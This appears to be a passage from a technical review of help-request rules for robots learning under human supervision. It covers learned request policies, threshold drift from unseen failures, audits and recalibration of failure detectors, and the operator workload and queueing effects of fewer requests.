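AIM assumes that the expert behaves correctly. *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* argues that people are often too cautious near hazards and that a rule trained on their takeovers will copy this caution. In its system, AGSA, the person rates each request as justified or not, takes control for a fixed number of steps, and then judges whether this stretch of control went better than their previous one. From these answers, a network learns the long-term value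 of asking and of carrying on, and the robot asks when asking has the higher value. The person judges requests after the robot makes them, which is easier than deciding in real time when to take over.

To test the request rule separately, Xue and colleagues replaced it with a rule that imitates takeovers and left the rest of the system unchanged. They used three simulated walking and running tasks, with networks again standing in for people. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, the replacement lowered the average score from 94 to 90 on one task, from 87 to 77 on another and from 118 to 6 on the third. The benefit of the original rule evidently depends heavily on the task.

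In another experiment, students supervised a simulated car with random control delays that imitated remote operation. People were involved in 39.5% of steps with AGSA and 47% with a rule that imitates takeovers. The cars trained with AGSA succeeded in 40% of test drives, while those trained with the other rule succeeded in none. This comparison doesn't isolate the request rule, because the two methods also train the driving policy differently. AGSA still requires a lot of human work, since people are involved in about two-fifths of steps and also give ratings.

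### Predicting whether help would be useful

Even a perfect failure detector can ask at the wrong time, because a person may be unable to prevent the failure. The value of asking is

(chance of failure alone − chance of failure with help) × cost of a failure − cost of a request.

With the earlier costs of 20 for a failure and 1 for a request, suppose a robot in a blocked tunnel has a 60% chance of failing alone and a 57% chance with help. Asking would lower the expected cost of failure by only 0.6, less than the cost of the request, so the robot should carry on. At another spot, its chance of failing is 20% alone but 2% with help, so asking would save 3.6 and is worthwhile. A failure detector would rank the tunnel as the greater need for help because the robot is more likely to fail there alone.

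Human help can also do harm. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka et al., 2026), 27 people supervised a robot exploring four simulated tunnels. They all watched the same recording of the robot and could intervene once in each tunnel by giving it a new point to head for. The researchers then ran the simulation forward and compared the area the robot explored with the area it would have explored alone.

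Interventions by novices gave no significant improvement over the robot alone, and some made things worse. Intermediate and experienced operators did better. In one tunnel, the robot on its own outperformed the people, because it made no serious mistake until late in the run and few of them noticed it. Novices stepped in earlier than the others and, among the 19 people who rated their confidence, were about as confident as the experienced operators. An operator's confidence is therefore a poor guide to the value of their help. (The experienced group had only five members, and the analysis treats each person's four runs as independent, so the differences between groups are less certain than the reported significance suggests.)

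Earlier work estimated the value of particular kinds of help. *Value of Assistance for Grasping* (2023) predicts how much an extra observation would improve a robot's grasp. *REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025) compares forms of human input by how much each is expected to reduce the policy's uncertainty. This measure is reasonable if the person is right, but bad advice can also make a policy more certain.

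The value of asking also depends on whether the person will agree to help. The robot in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) estimates the probability of this from the person's earlier answers. In one example, the estimate dropped to 5% after two refusals. When the robot explained that it couldn't use scissors, the person accepted its next two requests and the estimate rose to 80%. The robot relies too much on the person if the estimate is too high, and attempts steps it is bad at if the estimate is too low.

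### Learned requests in a search robot

The tunnel data also supplied the training material for a request rule that takes the effect of help into account. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, describe a network that reads the last 100 time steps of the robot's movement and exploration, together with maps of nearby obstacles. It has three outputs:

- the long-term values of asking and of carrying on, which decide whether the robot asks
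- a prediction of how much progress the robot will make alone
- a prediction of how much progress will follow a human intervention.

Training the network to make the two predictions helps its shared layers represent information useful for deciding when to ask for help. The predictions don't trigger requests themselves.

During training, a step earns +1 if the robot explores new ground and −1 if it doesn't. A request that leads to an intervention and then to progress earns

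1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ)),

where Δ is the increase in explored area. Any positive Δ gives a reward between 6 and 11. If no progress follows the intervention, the reward is −1. If nobody responds, the request earns +1 when the robot stays stuck and −1 when it frees itself.

This reward doesn't subtract the progress the robot would have made alone, so a robot about to free itself can earn at least 6 by asking first, if somebody intervenes. The helpfulness prediction has the same weakness, because its labels record the progress after an intervention, not the progress the intervention caused. To check the effect of help, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 simulated situations with and without it. The robot explored an average of 7.7 square metres more with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0), but this doesn't show that it asks where help is most useful.

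The simulations compared the learned rule with three others. The fixed rule asks for help if the robot moves less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or explores nothing new for 10 seconds. A second rule asks when the robot's predicted progress without help is below 0.2 and predicted helpfulness is above 0.2. The third, LinUCB, learns which choice has the better immediate reward but doesn't plan ahead. Simulated helpers, modelled on the people in the tunnel experiment, answered every request immediately.

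| Request rule | Area, expert helpers (m²) | Area per request | Area, novice helpers (m²) | Area per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 199 | 8.3 | 190 | 4.7 |
| Two predictions | 219 | 14.6 | 205 | 10.8 |
| LinUCB | 224 | 16.8 | 206 | 13.2 |
| Learned rule | 232 | 21.1 | 217 | 16.7 |

With novice helpers, the fixed rule made roughly 40 requests per run and the learned rule roughly 13, an estimate from dividing the area explored by the area explored per request. Removing the prediction of helpfulness lowered the explored area only from 217 to 216 square metres, even though this prediction should matter most with novices, whose help is least reliable. Progress in the ten seconds after a request fell more, from 12.0 to 8.1 square metres.

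None of the alternatives asks for help based only on a learned failure prediction. Even the version without the two extra predictions was trained with rewards that depended on what happened after help. So the experiments show that this rule beats a simple timer, but not how much of the gain comes from predicting the value of help instead of failure.

Jiang and colleagues then tested the learned rule with 20 people, mostly novices, who supervised a four-legged Spot robot exploring outdoors. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions in random order, one without requests, one with the fixed rule and one with the learned rule. They could guide the robot at any time and also had to check objects it had detected in camera images. After each session, they rated their workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, where a higher score means more work.

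| | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored area (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Requests per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests followed by intervention and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

Based on these averages, successful requests fell from about 8.0 per session under the fixed rule to about 6.7 under the learned rule, while unsuccessful requests fell from about 9.0 to 4.0. Most of the reduction therefore came from unsuccessful requests.

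Workload was significantly lower with the learned rule than in either other condition. But the fixed rule alone produced nearly two-thirds of the drop from the no-request condition (7.8 of 12.1 points). Participants said requests were most useful while they were busy checking objects. A builder with no request system could therefore get much of the benefit from a simple timer before collecting any training data.

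Trust was slightly higher with the fixed rule, but the differences between conditions could be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people found requests under the fixed rule easier to understand because they came when the robot had visibly stopped or slowed down. With a learned rule, the robot may ask before the person can see anything wrong.

The robot's abilities and its request rule stayed the same throughout the study. The rule is "adaptive" in that it responds to the current situation, but updating it during operation remains future work. If engineers improved the robot's navigation, the prediction model would underestimate what the robot could do alone until they retrained the model.

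### Learning the value of help as the robot improves

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) updates the estimated value of help while a robot arm learns by trial and error. The system chooses between the arm's own policy and two automated helpers. One helper steers the arm back towards a demonstrated path, and the other, called CodePolicy, runs a programmed sequence of movements. After each stretch of control, the system updates its estimate of that choice's value using the task reward minus penalties for using a helper and for taking a long time. A person can step in for safety but isn't one of the system's choices.

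Such a system can become too reliant on its helpers. If they do well at first, the policy rarely gets control and its improvement goes unnoticed. Lin and colleagues therefore schedule regular probes, periods when the arm must work without the automated helpers, to measure the unaided performance that takeovers hide. A probe normally succeeds if the arm makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. Several successes in a row make the next probes longer, while straying or a safety problem makes them shorter. Because probes withhold help when the robot may need it, they are more suitable for an arm handling a ring on a table than for a car in traffic.

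On a ring-transfer task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success without help rose from 0% to 88%. Replacing the learned choice with fixed probabilities lowered final success to 75%. Both versions used probes, so the experiment doesn't show how much the probes contributed.

On Lin and colleagues' five tasks, people controlled only 0.77% of training steps, but people and automated helpers together controlled 56%. Most of the saving in human effort came from handing the work to software. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system from the same laboratory that uses a fixed threshold and asks for automated help when estimated progress stalls. On the same five tasks, that system left people in control for 18.8% of steps. The newer system also has CodePolicy, and its success rate fell to zero on both tasks where Lin and colleagues tried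 removing that component, so the gap between the two systems doesn't measure the benefit of adapting the request rule.

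## Keeping the threshold from drifting

Most of the update rules described so far learn from records that the threshold helped to produce. After the threshold loosens, people look at the robot less often. They see fewer failures and take over less, which makes the next update more likely to loosen the threshold further. This can lead to threshold drift, in which the threshold moves away from the level its safety target requires. Drift is hard to spot because an improving robot also makes fewer requests and needs fewer takeovers.

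### Failures nobody saw

ARMADA's equal steps settle the threshold where missed failures are as common as false alarms. But people can only report the missed failures they notice, and a robot working alone may leave a part half-inserted without anyone finding out that day. If people notice one missed failure in five, the threshold settles where noticed missed failures are as common as false alarms, so there are actually five times as many missed failures as false alarms.

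The table applies this to the thousand-episode example, using the same bell curves as before and a robot that would fail 50 times without help.

| Missed failures noticed | Requests | False alarms | Missed failures in the log | Actual missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | about 16 | about 16 | about 16 |
| One in five | 30 | about 5 | about 5 | about 25 |

Every figure the engineer can see is better in the second row, but the robot now misses half of its failures. At 1 unit per request and 20 per missed failure, the total cost rises from about 377 to about 530. The log doesn't show this, so any hint has to come from elsewhere, for instance if the next machine on the line rejects more parts than expected from the robot's recorded success rate.

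*Streaming Failure Forecasting* moves the threshold only after successful runs, which creates a different problem when a person rescues a run. If the person answers a request and saves the task, the log may record a success. The rule then treats the warranted request as a false alarm and raises the threshold. Engineers should therefore record rescued runs as "outcome unknown". An unnoticed failure does little harm, because it counts as a success without an alarm and lowers the threshold slightly.

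Unseen failures also distort thresholds that come from a formula. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) built a warning system for a simulated quadcopter. If a share β of flights would fail, and unwarned failures must stay below a share η of all flights, the system may miss at most η/β of the failures. With η = 1%, the permitted miss rate is 5% when β is 20%, and 20% when β is 5%. The higher miss rate is acceptable if β is correct. But if people see only half of the failures, they will estimate β at 5% when it is really 10%, and unwarned failures can reach 2% of flights.

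The evidence on wrong outcome labels is indirect. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* flipped a fifth of the outcome labels at random and measured how well the learned score still ranked failures. ROC-AUC fell by 0.6 to 3.8 percentage points in simulation and by 3.6 on recorded runs of real robot arms. Leaving out half of the outcomes made no clear difference in simulation but lowered ROC-AUC by 6 points on the real runs, which had far fewer outcomes to learn from. These tests changed the labels used to train the score, not those used to set the threshold. The flips also went in both directions, whereas unseen failures are all logged as successes. The claim that unseen failures loosen a threshold is therefore an inference from the arithmetic of the rule.

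### Auditing the episodes without requests

To find missed failures, someone has to check episodes in which the robot did not ask for help. In a random audit, a person reviews recordings of a fixed share of these episodes and labels how each one ended.

In the thousand-episode example, the looser threshold produced about 69 requests. That left about 930 unflagged episodes, of which 10 were missed failures. A 5% audit of the unflagged episodes covers about 47. Each missed failure has a 95% chance of being left out of the audit, so the chance that all ten are left out is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

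An engineer learns almost nothing from an audit of this size that finds no failures. After 47 episodes without a failure, the engineer can be 95% confident only that there were fewer than 57 missed failures, which is a higher limit than the 50 failures the robot would have with no help at all.

A 10% audit would still find no missed failures about 35% of the time. To cut that to 5%, people would have to review about 26% of the unflagged episodes, or roughly 240. Six rounds of 5% audits would do equally well if the number of missed failures stayed the same from round to round.

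Audits can also take more work than loosening the threshold saves. The looser threshold avoided 71 requests. If reviewing a recording takes as much effort as answering a request, the 5% audit uses up two-thirds of that saving, and the 26% audit takes more than three times the effort saved. Recordings are easier to handle than requests, since people can watch them at high speed and at a convenient time. An AI model might do a first pass for about a cent per run, the price that Podolinsky and colleagues paid for labels. But their model described runs already known to have failed, which is easier than finding the failures.

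Missed failures may also be concentrated in a few tasks. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) describes a system in which a detector triggers an automatic recovery. In 30,000 simulated episodes, only 29 failures happened without a trigger, and 23 of those came from one of three policies on one of four task suites. An engineer should therefore draw the audit sample separately for each task and policy, then review more episodes wherever failures turn up. (Triggers are cheap in that system because nobody has to answer them, so a robot that calls a person would probably miss more.)

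Reviewing more of the episodes that came close to the threshold can also help. Suppose 8 of the 10 missed failures are among the 100 unflagged episodes with the highest scores. If people keep to the same 47 reviews but choose 30 from those 100 and 17 from the other 830, they will find at least one missed failure about 95% of the time. But if all ten are confident mistakes with low scores, they will find none about 81% of the time, which is worse than with a plain random audit. Some of the reviews should therefore always go to the lower-scoring episodes.

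Audit results must be weighted before they are used to correct a threshold. In a 5% audit, each failure found counts as 20, because it had a 1 in 20 chance of being selected. Zhao and colleagues divide their updates by the probability of getting a label for the same reason. The resulting estimate is right on average but very noisy. In the example, the true number of failures is 10, but the estimate is zero six times in ten and at least 20 the rest of the time. Under ARMADA's rule, a single audited failure with a weight of 20 would move the percentile by 50 points instead of 2.5. Pooling audits over several rounds and making one correction is safer.

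A simulated test in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* suggests that weighting can make forecasts worse when data are scarce. Half of the alarms stopped the robot, which hid the run's outcome. To compensate, the researchers counted the other alarmed runs twice. The change in ROC-AUC ranged from −1.9 to +0.2 points with the weights and from −0.4 to +0.6 without them.

### When fewer requests justify fewer requests

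Sirius-Fleet sets its novelty threshold from the intervention ratio. Once people watch the robot only when it asks for help, that ratio also depends on the threshold. A looser threshold leads to fewer takeovers, and the drop then counts as evidence that the robot needs less help.

With a badly designed rule, this loop never stops. Suppose the system cuts the request rate by whatever percentage the intervention ratio fell in the previous round, and that takeovers fall in proportion to requests. One quiet week lowers the ratio by 20%. The system then cuts requests by 20%, so takeovers also fall by 20%, which leads to another 20% cut. After ten such cuts, the robot makes only 11% of its original requests, although it has not improved.

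The 5.5% floor in Sirius-Fleet's formula limits how far the threshold can drift. Suppose a policy never improves and people control half of the steps in the supervised round. The formula then sets the threshold so that 8.4% of validation states exceed it. If people control 40% of the steps once they watch only on request, and their share afterwards changes in proportion to the share of states flagged, the threshold settles where about 6.9% of states exceed it, which is a modest drift. This is only an inference. The policy improved during the published rounds, so the results can neither confirm this feedback loop nor rule it out.

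An engineer can detect the loop by running some episodes without any human help. If the intervention ratio keeps falling while the autonomous success rate stays flat, the threshold is causing the drop.

One safeguard is a minimum request rate. The robot asks for help in a random sample of episodes, say 2%, whatever its score, and a person watches those episodes from start to finish. The system then calculates the intervention ratio from these episodes alone, so that the threshold can't influence it. Random requests also continue to supply labels if the threshold rises so high that the robot would otherwise never ask. In the thousand-episode example, they would add about 20 requests, of which perhaps one would prevent a failure. But 20 episodes give only a rough estimate, particularly when operators differ as much as the students who supervised Sirius.

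The second safeguard is to cap how far the threshold can loosen in one round, while letting it tighten immediately. If requests could fall by at most 10% per round, the runaway rule above would leave 53% of the original requests after six rounds, compared with 26% without the cap. The cap slows drift but doesn't stop it, which gives the audits more time to detect it. It also delays justified loosening. Going from 140 requests to 69 would take seven rounds instead of one, and the operator would answer about 180 extra requests.

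The cap should limit how many help requests a new threshold removes, not how much its numerical value changes. The number removed can be measured by running the old and new thresholds on the same recorded episodes. In an offline test of one detector, *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* reports that a threshold of 0.90 caught 96% of failing runs and raised false alarms on 6.1% of successful ones, while a threshold of 0.99 caught 80% and raised false alarms on 2.0%. Across the 2,772 test runs, raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 would avoid about 108 false alarms but miss about 22 more failures. A cap of 0.1 per round on the threshold's value would have allowed that whole increase at once.

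Capping the individual steps of quantile tracking can change its target. In the success-only rule, the ratio between the upward and downward steps sets the 10% target, so halving only the upward step would raise it to 18%. A builder should leave the steps unchanged and cap the total loosening at the end of the round.

### When all of the robot's behaviour gets worse

ThriftyDAgger and AIM set their thresholds at a percentile of the robot's own scores. If a dirty lens raises every score, the thresholds rise too.

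If failures for the robot in the example rose from 50 to 400 per thousand episodes, the robot would make many more requests with a threshold fixed at its old value, but not with one always set at the top 14% of recent scores.

| Failures without help | Threshold | Requests | Share warranted | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | either | 140 | 32% | 5 |
| 400 | fixed | 420 | 86% | 40 |
| 400 | top 14% of recent scores | 140 | 99% | about 261 |

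The operator would see the usual number of requests, nearly all of them warranted, so the robot might seem to have become better at asking. The warning signs are a rising threshold and a share of warranted requests that stays high, since that share should fall as a robot improves. ThriftyDAgger's pool also contains scores from older episodes, which would slow the threshold's rise.

Changes in the surroundings can make a robot this much worse. In one simulated suite in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, the policy failed in 12% of episodes under normal conditions and in 27% when the light dropped to a quarter of its usual strength. It failed in 38% when the gripper fingers were worn, which the camera images don't show. The researchers chose the strength of each change to bring failures near 40%, so these figures don't show how often such losses happen in practice. The closest measurement of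 the threshold problem comes from the simulated rule that held alarms to 10% of all runs and flagged only 29% of the failing ones.

To prevent this, an engineer can keep a fixed reference set of successful runs and check after every update how many of them the threshold would flag. If the target is 10% and the current threshold flags 2%, it has drifted. When the robot really does get worse, requests under this safeguard triple from 140 to 420, which may be more than the operator can answer. A request budget is safe in that situation only if the robot stops working once it has used up the budget.

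### When the calibration runs no longer match the robot

The reference set goes out of date when the policy, scene, sensors or operator change. The evidence is strongest for this form of drift. The false-alarm rates below come from simulated robot arms.

| Monitor | Tested on | Target | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG with an ordinary conformal threshold | familiar tasks | 20% | 19.2% |
| VLA-TuG with an ordinary conformal threshold | new tasks | 20% | 37.2% |
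| SAFE-style probe | new tasks | 5% | 26.5% |
| Time since the gripper last made progress | new runs of the same tasks | 5% | 7.0–7.3% |

The first two rows come from Podolinsky and colleagues. False alarms rose while the share of failures caught in time fell from 73% to 62%, and no change of threshold fixes both problems. The strictness of the target also mattered. Half of the ordinary thresholds still held on new tasks at a 10% limit, but none did at 30% or above.

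The last two rows come from *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), which also calculates how many false alarms are tolerable if each alarm stops the robot and resets the task. It counts a reset as 1 unit and a typical successful episode as 0.1. For one policy, catching a failure saved only about 0.09 units of wasted time, while a false alarm added about 1.24. Since 14% of episodes failed and the monitor caught 88% of them, alarms were worth acting on only if fewer than 1.0% of successful runs triggered one. The measured rate was 7.25%, so ignoring every alarm would have wasted less time than acting on them.

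By the same formula, the acceptable false-alarm rate drops to about 0.4% for a robot that fails in 5% of episodes. A calibration error that was harmless early in deployment can therefore become a problem as the robot improves. These figures don't account for damage, because every failure in the study was a time-out. A higher false-alarm rate would be acceptable for a robot that can break things.

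The clearest evidence from real robot arms concerns the score. When *Streaming Failure Forecasting* switched the task or the policy version, the frozen monitor's ROC-AUC fell from 72% to 55% for one of four VLAs. It fell by 7 to 9 points for two others and stayed at 58% for the fourth. Such a loss is common but not certain, and a builder can't know in advance whether it will occur.

This kind of failure can occur even when the false-alarm rate stays on target. In one simulated suite from the same work, a monitor with a frozen score and a moving threshold kept false alarms at about 10% after each change but flagged only 39% of the failing runs. With a score that kept learning, the same threshold rule flagged 92%. Agia points out that even the limit on false alarms is not guaranteed when conditions change, unless the builder makes assumptions about the change or has recorded failures.

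Calibrating on failures helps only with the kinds of failure in the recordings. Feldman and colleagues calibrated their quadcopter's warning system to miss at most 5% of crashes, using flights that all started on one side of a room with pillars. When more flights started on the other side, and the quadcopter hit different pillars, the miss rate rose well above 5%. It stayed near 5% when a quarter of the calibration crashes came from the other side. If a new kind of failure makes up a fifth of all failures, and the system misses all of them and 5% of the rest, the overall miss rate is 24%. Their theoretical bound for that case is about 40%.

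The effects of several kinds of change remain largely unmeasured. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) warn that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour also invalidate a conformal threshold. They recommend refitting it in long deployments, but they did not test these effects. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that changed conditions can also alter the robot's speed, which disrupts any threshold that varies with time.

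One precaution is to calibrate on changed conditions before the robot meets them. *SAFECAST* adds clutter, distractor objects and reworded instructions to some of the runs used to train and calibrate a *SAFE* probe. On real arms, this raised the area under the detection curve from 0.26 to 0.38 for one policy and from 0.55 to 0.67 for a second. (The area covers only the thresholds tested, so 0.5 does not mean guessing.) For the second policy, changing only the calibration runs gave nearly all of the gain.

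Those results are less impressive when measured by F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On the first real policy, *SAFECAST* raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.54, but flagging every run as a failure would have scored 0.73, because most runs failed. The experiments also compare methods under changed conditions without measuring how much worse each performs there than under familiar ones. Changes outside the chosen set can still make the detector fail, and the method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee.

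The other precaution is to recalibrate after every policy update and every known change to the cameras, gripper or workplace. VLA-TuG's detector trains in about seven seconds on one graphics card, and its threshold takes less than two milliseconds to calculate. Collecting the runs needed for calibration takes far longer. Even with 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures per trial, no threshold passed Podolinsky and colleagues' joint test at a 10% false-alarm limit. When no threshold passes, people have to supervise the robot until there are more data or a better detector.

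Software that detects changes is too unreliable to be the only trigger for recalibration. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, one detector fired a median of 17 episodes late in simulation, and on the real runs it fired for only one of the four VLAs. It needed 30 runs for comparison but had only 15 from before the switch. Engineers usually know when they have installed a new policy, so they can schedule recalibration for those changes and use software to look for unannounced ones.

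A new operator may also need a new calibration. Feldman and colleagues suggest building a separate warning region from each operator's labels and checking how well it covers the failures the other operator marked. If both regions cover those failures well enough, the builder can pool the data. If not, the operators disagree about what is unsafe, and the robot can ask for help whenever either region would trigger a warning. This respects both operators' standards but produces more requests.

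### When harmless runs outweigh rare, severe failures

A limit on missed failures normally counts every failure equally. Of the 254 real-arm failures that Podolinsky and colleagues recorded, 57% were failed grasps, which seldom damage anything. In about 9%, the robot knocked over, pushed away or dropped an object. A detector could miss all of these and still meet a 10% limit on missed failures. The problem would not show up in the logs unless someone had recorded the type of each failure.

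Update rules also treat unequal failures as equal. ARMADA's threshold moves as far after a false alarm as after a collision, and the success-only rule doesn't respond to a collision at all. A thousand uneventful towel folds can therefore loosen a threshold that the robot also uses when it handles a glass. No experiment described here measured this effect on a robot, but it follows from how these rules count failures.

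The remedy is to set a separate threshold for each level of severity. Under the cost rule, if a failed grasp is 5 times as bad as a request, the robot should ask when the chance of a failed grasp is above 20%. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a request, it should ask when the chance of a collision is above 0.1%. The system then needs to predict the type of failure as well as its probability. VLA-TuG attempts this, but its accuracy, averaged across failure types, was about 54% on familiar real tasks and only about 22% on new ones, where always guessing the most common type would score 20%. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest responding to the riskiest of the three most likely types, which is more cautious but means calling people for many failures that would have been harmless.

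Severe failures are also the hardest to calibrate for. Just as a 1% limit on false alarms needs 99 successful runs, a 1% limit on missed failures needs 99 recorded failures of that type. Nobody would let a real robot cause 99 collisions, so they would have to be simulated, and the calibration runs might again not match the real robot's behavior.

Fixed physical limits are a safer guard against the worst outcomes than an adaptive threshold. They include a maximum contact force, a maximum speed near people and areas the arm can't enter. The controller enforces them whatever the warning score is, so unseen failures and an outdated calibration set can't loosen them. They will stop some legitimate work, such as pushing in a tight connector, and they catch only failures that involve force, speed or position. In 37% of the failures in Podolinsky and colleagues' largest simulated set, the robot acted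 on the wrong object, which it can do without exceeding any of these limits.

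## Working out what fewer requests do to the operator

Even a safe threshold can relieve operators less than intended, because answering requests is only part of their work. They also watch robots, interrupt other tasks, work out what a robot has been doing, control it, and reset the scene for the next run.

Loosening the threshold affects these parts differently. The number of interruptions falls with the number of requests. The operator may need longer to understand each situation, because they have seen less of the robot beforehand. Control time depends on how difficult the remaining cases are. Resets don't depend on requests, because somebody has to put the towel back on the table after every run. Removing requests altogether can add work. In Jiang and colleagues' test with a Spot robot, people reported the highest workload when the robot never asked for help and they had to notice its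 problems themselves.

### The burden formula

Hoque and colleagues put two of these parts, switching and controlling, into a formula for the burden on a person:

burden = C × (L + I)

C is the number of times control passes to the person. L is the delay per takeover, in time steps, including both the handover and the hand-back. I is the average number of actions the person takes per takeover. The burden is therefore the number of takeovers times the delay per takeover, plus the total time the person is in control.

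For the simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, the counts per successful episode were as follows.

| Algorithm | Takeovers, training | Human actions, training | Takeovers, finished policy | Human actions, finished policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 4.00 | 19.5 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 1.73 | 12.6 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 1.15 | 17.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 1.35 | 21.3 |

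During training, ThriftyDAgger's burden on the operator is 0.88L + 43.6 and LazyDAgger's is 1.46L + 13.2, where L is the burden of one switch, measured in steps. ThriftyDAgger's burden is lower only if L is more than 30.4 / 0.58, or about 52 steps. With the finished policies, the break-even point is about 23 steps.

In Hoque and colleagues' study with human participants, described below, one action took a person about two seconds. At that pace, 52 steps take nearly two minutes. That is a long time for someone who only has to turn to another screen, but plausible for someone who has to walk across a warehouse.

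The break-even point also depends on which episodes count. The table leaves out failed episodes, and LazyDAgger had many more of them. Over all 10,000 training steps, ThriftyDAgger required 84 takeovers and about 4,150 human actions, while LazyDAgger required 82 takeovers and about 1,000 actions. For the same amount of robot time, ThriftyDAgger was therefore the heavier burden at any switching delay. But its robot completed 76 tasks, compared with 37 for LazyDAgger's. Per completed task, including the help given in episodes that failed anyway, the break-even point is about 25 steps. With the finished policies, ThriftyDAgger was lighter per completed task at any switching delay, because LazyDAgger needed 2.7 takeovers and 26 actions for each success. The count per completed task is the better measure for a builder who cares about finished work.

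The formula doesn't count the time an operator spends watching the robot, so it favours human-gated schemes. If each switch counts as 10 steps, the training burden is about 35 for HG-DAgger and 52 for ThriftyDAgger. But HG-DAgger's operator also had to watch the robot for 97 steps per episode. If a step of watching counts even a fifth as much as a step of controlling, HG-DAgger has the larger burden.

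### Ten people, three robots and a memory game

Hoque and colleagues tested the effect on people by having ten participants supervise three simulated robots threading rings. When no robot needed help, the participants played the card-matching game Concentration. A chime signaled when to switch to the robot controls, and robots that needed help at the same time waited in a queue. Participants did not play the game when using HG-DAgger, because they had to watch all three robots. Each session lasted 350 time steps.

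| | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 198 | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Tasks completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Pairs found | no game | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Average idle steps per robot | not reported | 38.4 | 37.1 | 25.8 |

ThriftyDAgger did best on every measure. Participants completed 80% more robot tasks and found 58% more pairs with it than with LazyDAgger. This comparison of request rules doesn't show what happens to one operator as a robot improves.

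The timings help explain the game scores. ThriftyDAgger's participants controlled robots for 365 of 626 seconds, which left 260 seconds free. LazyDAgger left 194 seconds and SafeDAgger 165. SafeDAgger interrupted people more than twice as often as LazyDAgger, yet in both conditions they found about 6.4 pairs per free minute. The number of interruptions made no visible difference to how well people played between them, so most of the damage to the score came from lost time. (With ThriftyDAgger the pace was somewhat higher, at 7.6 pairs.)

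Interruptions affected how people felt. Participants rated SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger as more mentally demanding and more frustrating than the other two methods. They complained that SafeDAgger's robots kept asking for help in very similar situations, and that HG-DAgger made it hard to keep track of three robots at once. HG-DAgger required fewer human actions than LazyDAgger, so a builder who counted only actions would have wrongly ranked it as less demanding.

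The ratings came from the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. The full version has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. People usually rate each from 0 to 100, and researchers average the ratings, sometimes after weighting them by how much each scale mattered to the person. Hoque and colleagues used only mental demand and frustration, rated from 1 to 5, so their scores can't be compared directly with full NASA-TLX scores from other studies. Participants gave all their ratings after the last session, which meant they had to remember four sessions and could compare them directly. This may have exaggerated the differences.

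Even with the best request rule, participants controlled a robot in about half of the time steps. Six such robots would have needed a person's full attention.

### Fewer requests per robot, more robots per person

Suppose each request takes one minute of an operator's time. Five robots that each ask six times an hour take up half of the operator's time. If better policies halve each robot's request rate and the employer then assigns the operator ten robots, requests still take up half of the operator's time.

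A standard queueing model gives the waiting times. It assumes that requests arrive independently, that their lengths vary randomly around one minute, and that a robot that asks for help stops until somebody has helped it. Operators are slightly less busy than in the simple calculation, because a stopped robot makes no new requests.

| Robots | Operators | Requests per robot per hour | Share of time each operator is busy | Average wait |
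|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 44% | 28 seconds |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 46% | 39 seconds |
| 15 | 1 | 3 | 67% | 83 seconds |
| 20 | 1 | 3 | 84% | 167 seconds |
| 20 | 2, sharing one queue | 3 | 47% | 13 seconds |

With ten robots instead of five, the operator is slightly busier and each robot waits longer. Doubling the fleet again, to twenty, more than quadruples the wait. Having two operators share a queue helps a great deal, because one can cover while the other is busy.

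These waits also matter for the threshold, because a warning ten seconds before a failure is worth little if help takes 39 seconds to arrive, unless the robot can stop safely in the meantime. Adding robots therefore makes each request less valuable, even if the detector is unchanged.

Each request may also take longer than one minute. An operator with ten robots sees each of them half as often and may need more time to work out what is going on. If that adds 20 seconds per request, the same 30 requests take up 40 minutes of every hour instead of 30.

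Loosening the threshold can also save less time than the drop in requests suggests. In the thousand-episode example, the looser threshold cut requests from 140 to 69. If an operator takes 20 seconds to dismiss a false alarm and two minutes to perform a rescue, total time falls from about 122 minutes to 90. Halving the requests saves only about a quarter of the time because most of the requests that disappear are false alarms, which are quick to dismiss. The average request therefore takes 78 seconds instead of 52. Part of the saving also comes from the five extra failures that nobody rescues, and somebody may have to clean up after those.

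### Fleets that collect training data

Developers who want training data have a reason to keep operators busy. *ARMADA* queues requests and gives the oldest one to an idle operator. In 20-minute rounds, three towel-folding robots produced more than twice as much human takeover data as one robot. ARMADA's developers treat the busier operator as a sign of efficiency because the policy learns from takeovers. They also suggest using the drop in intervention rate to run more robots with about the same human effort, which is a reasonable goal but doesn't reduce the operator's workload.

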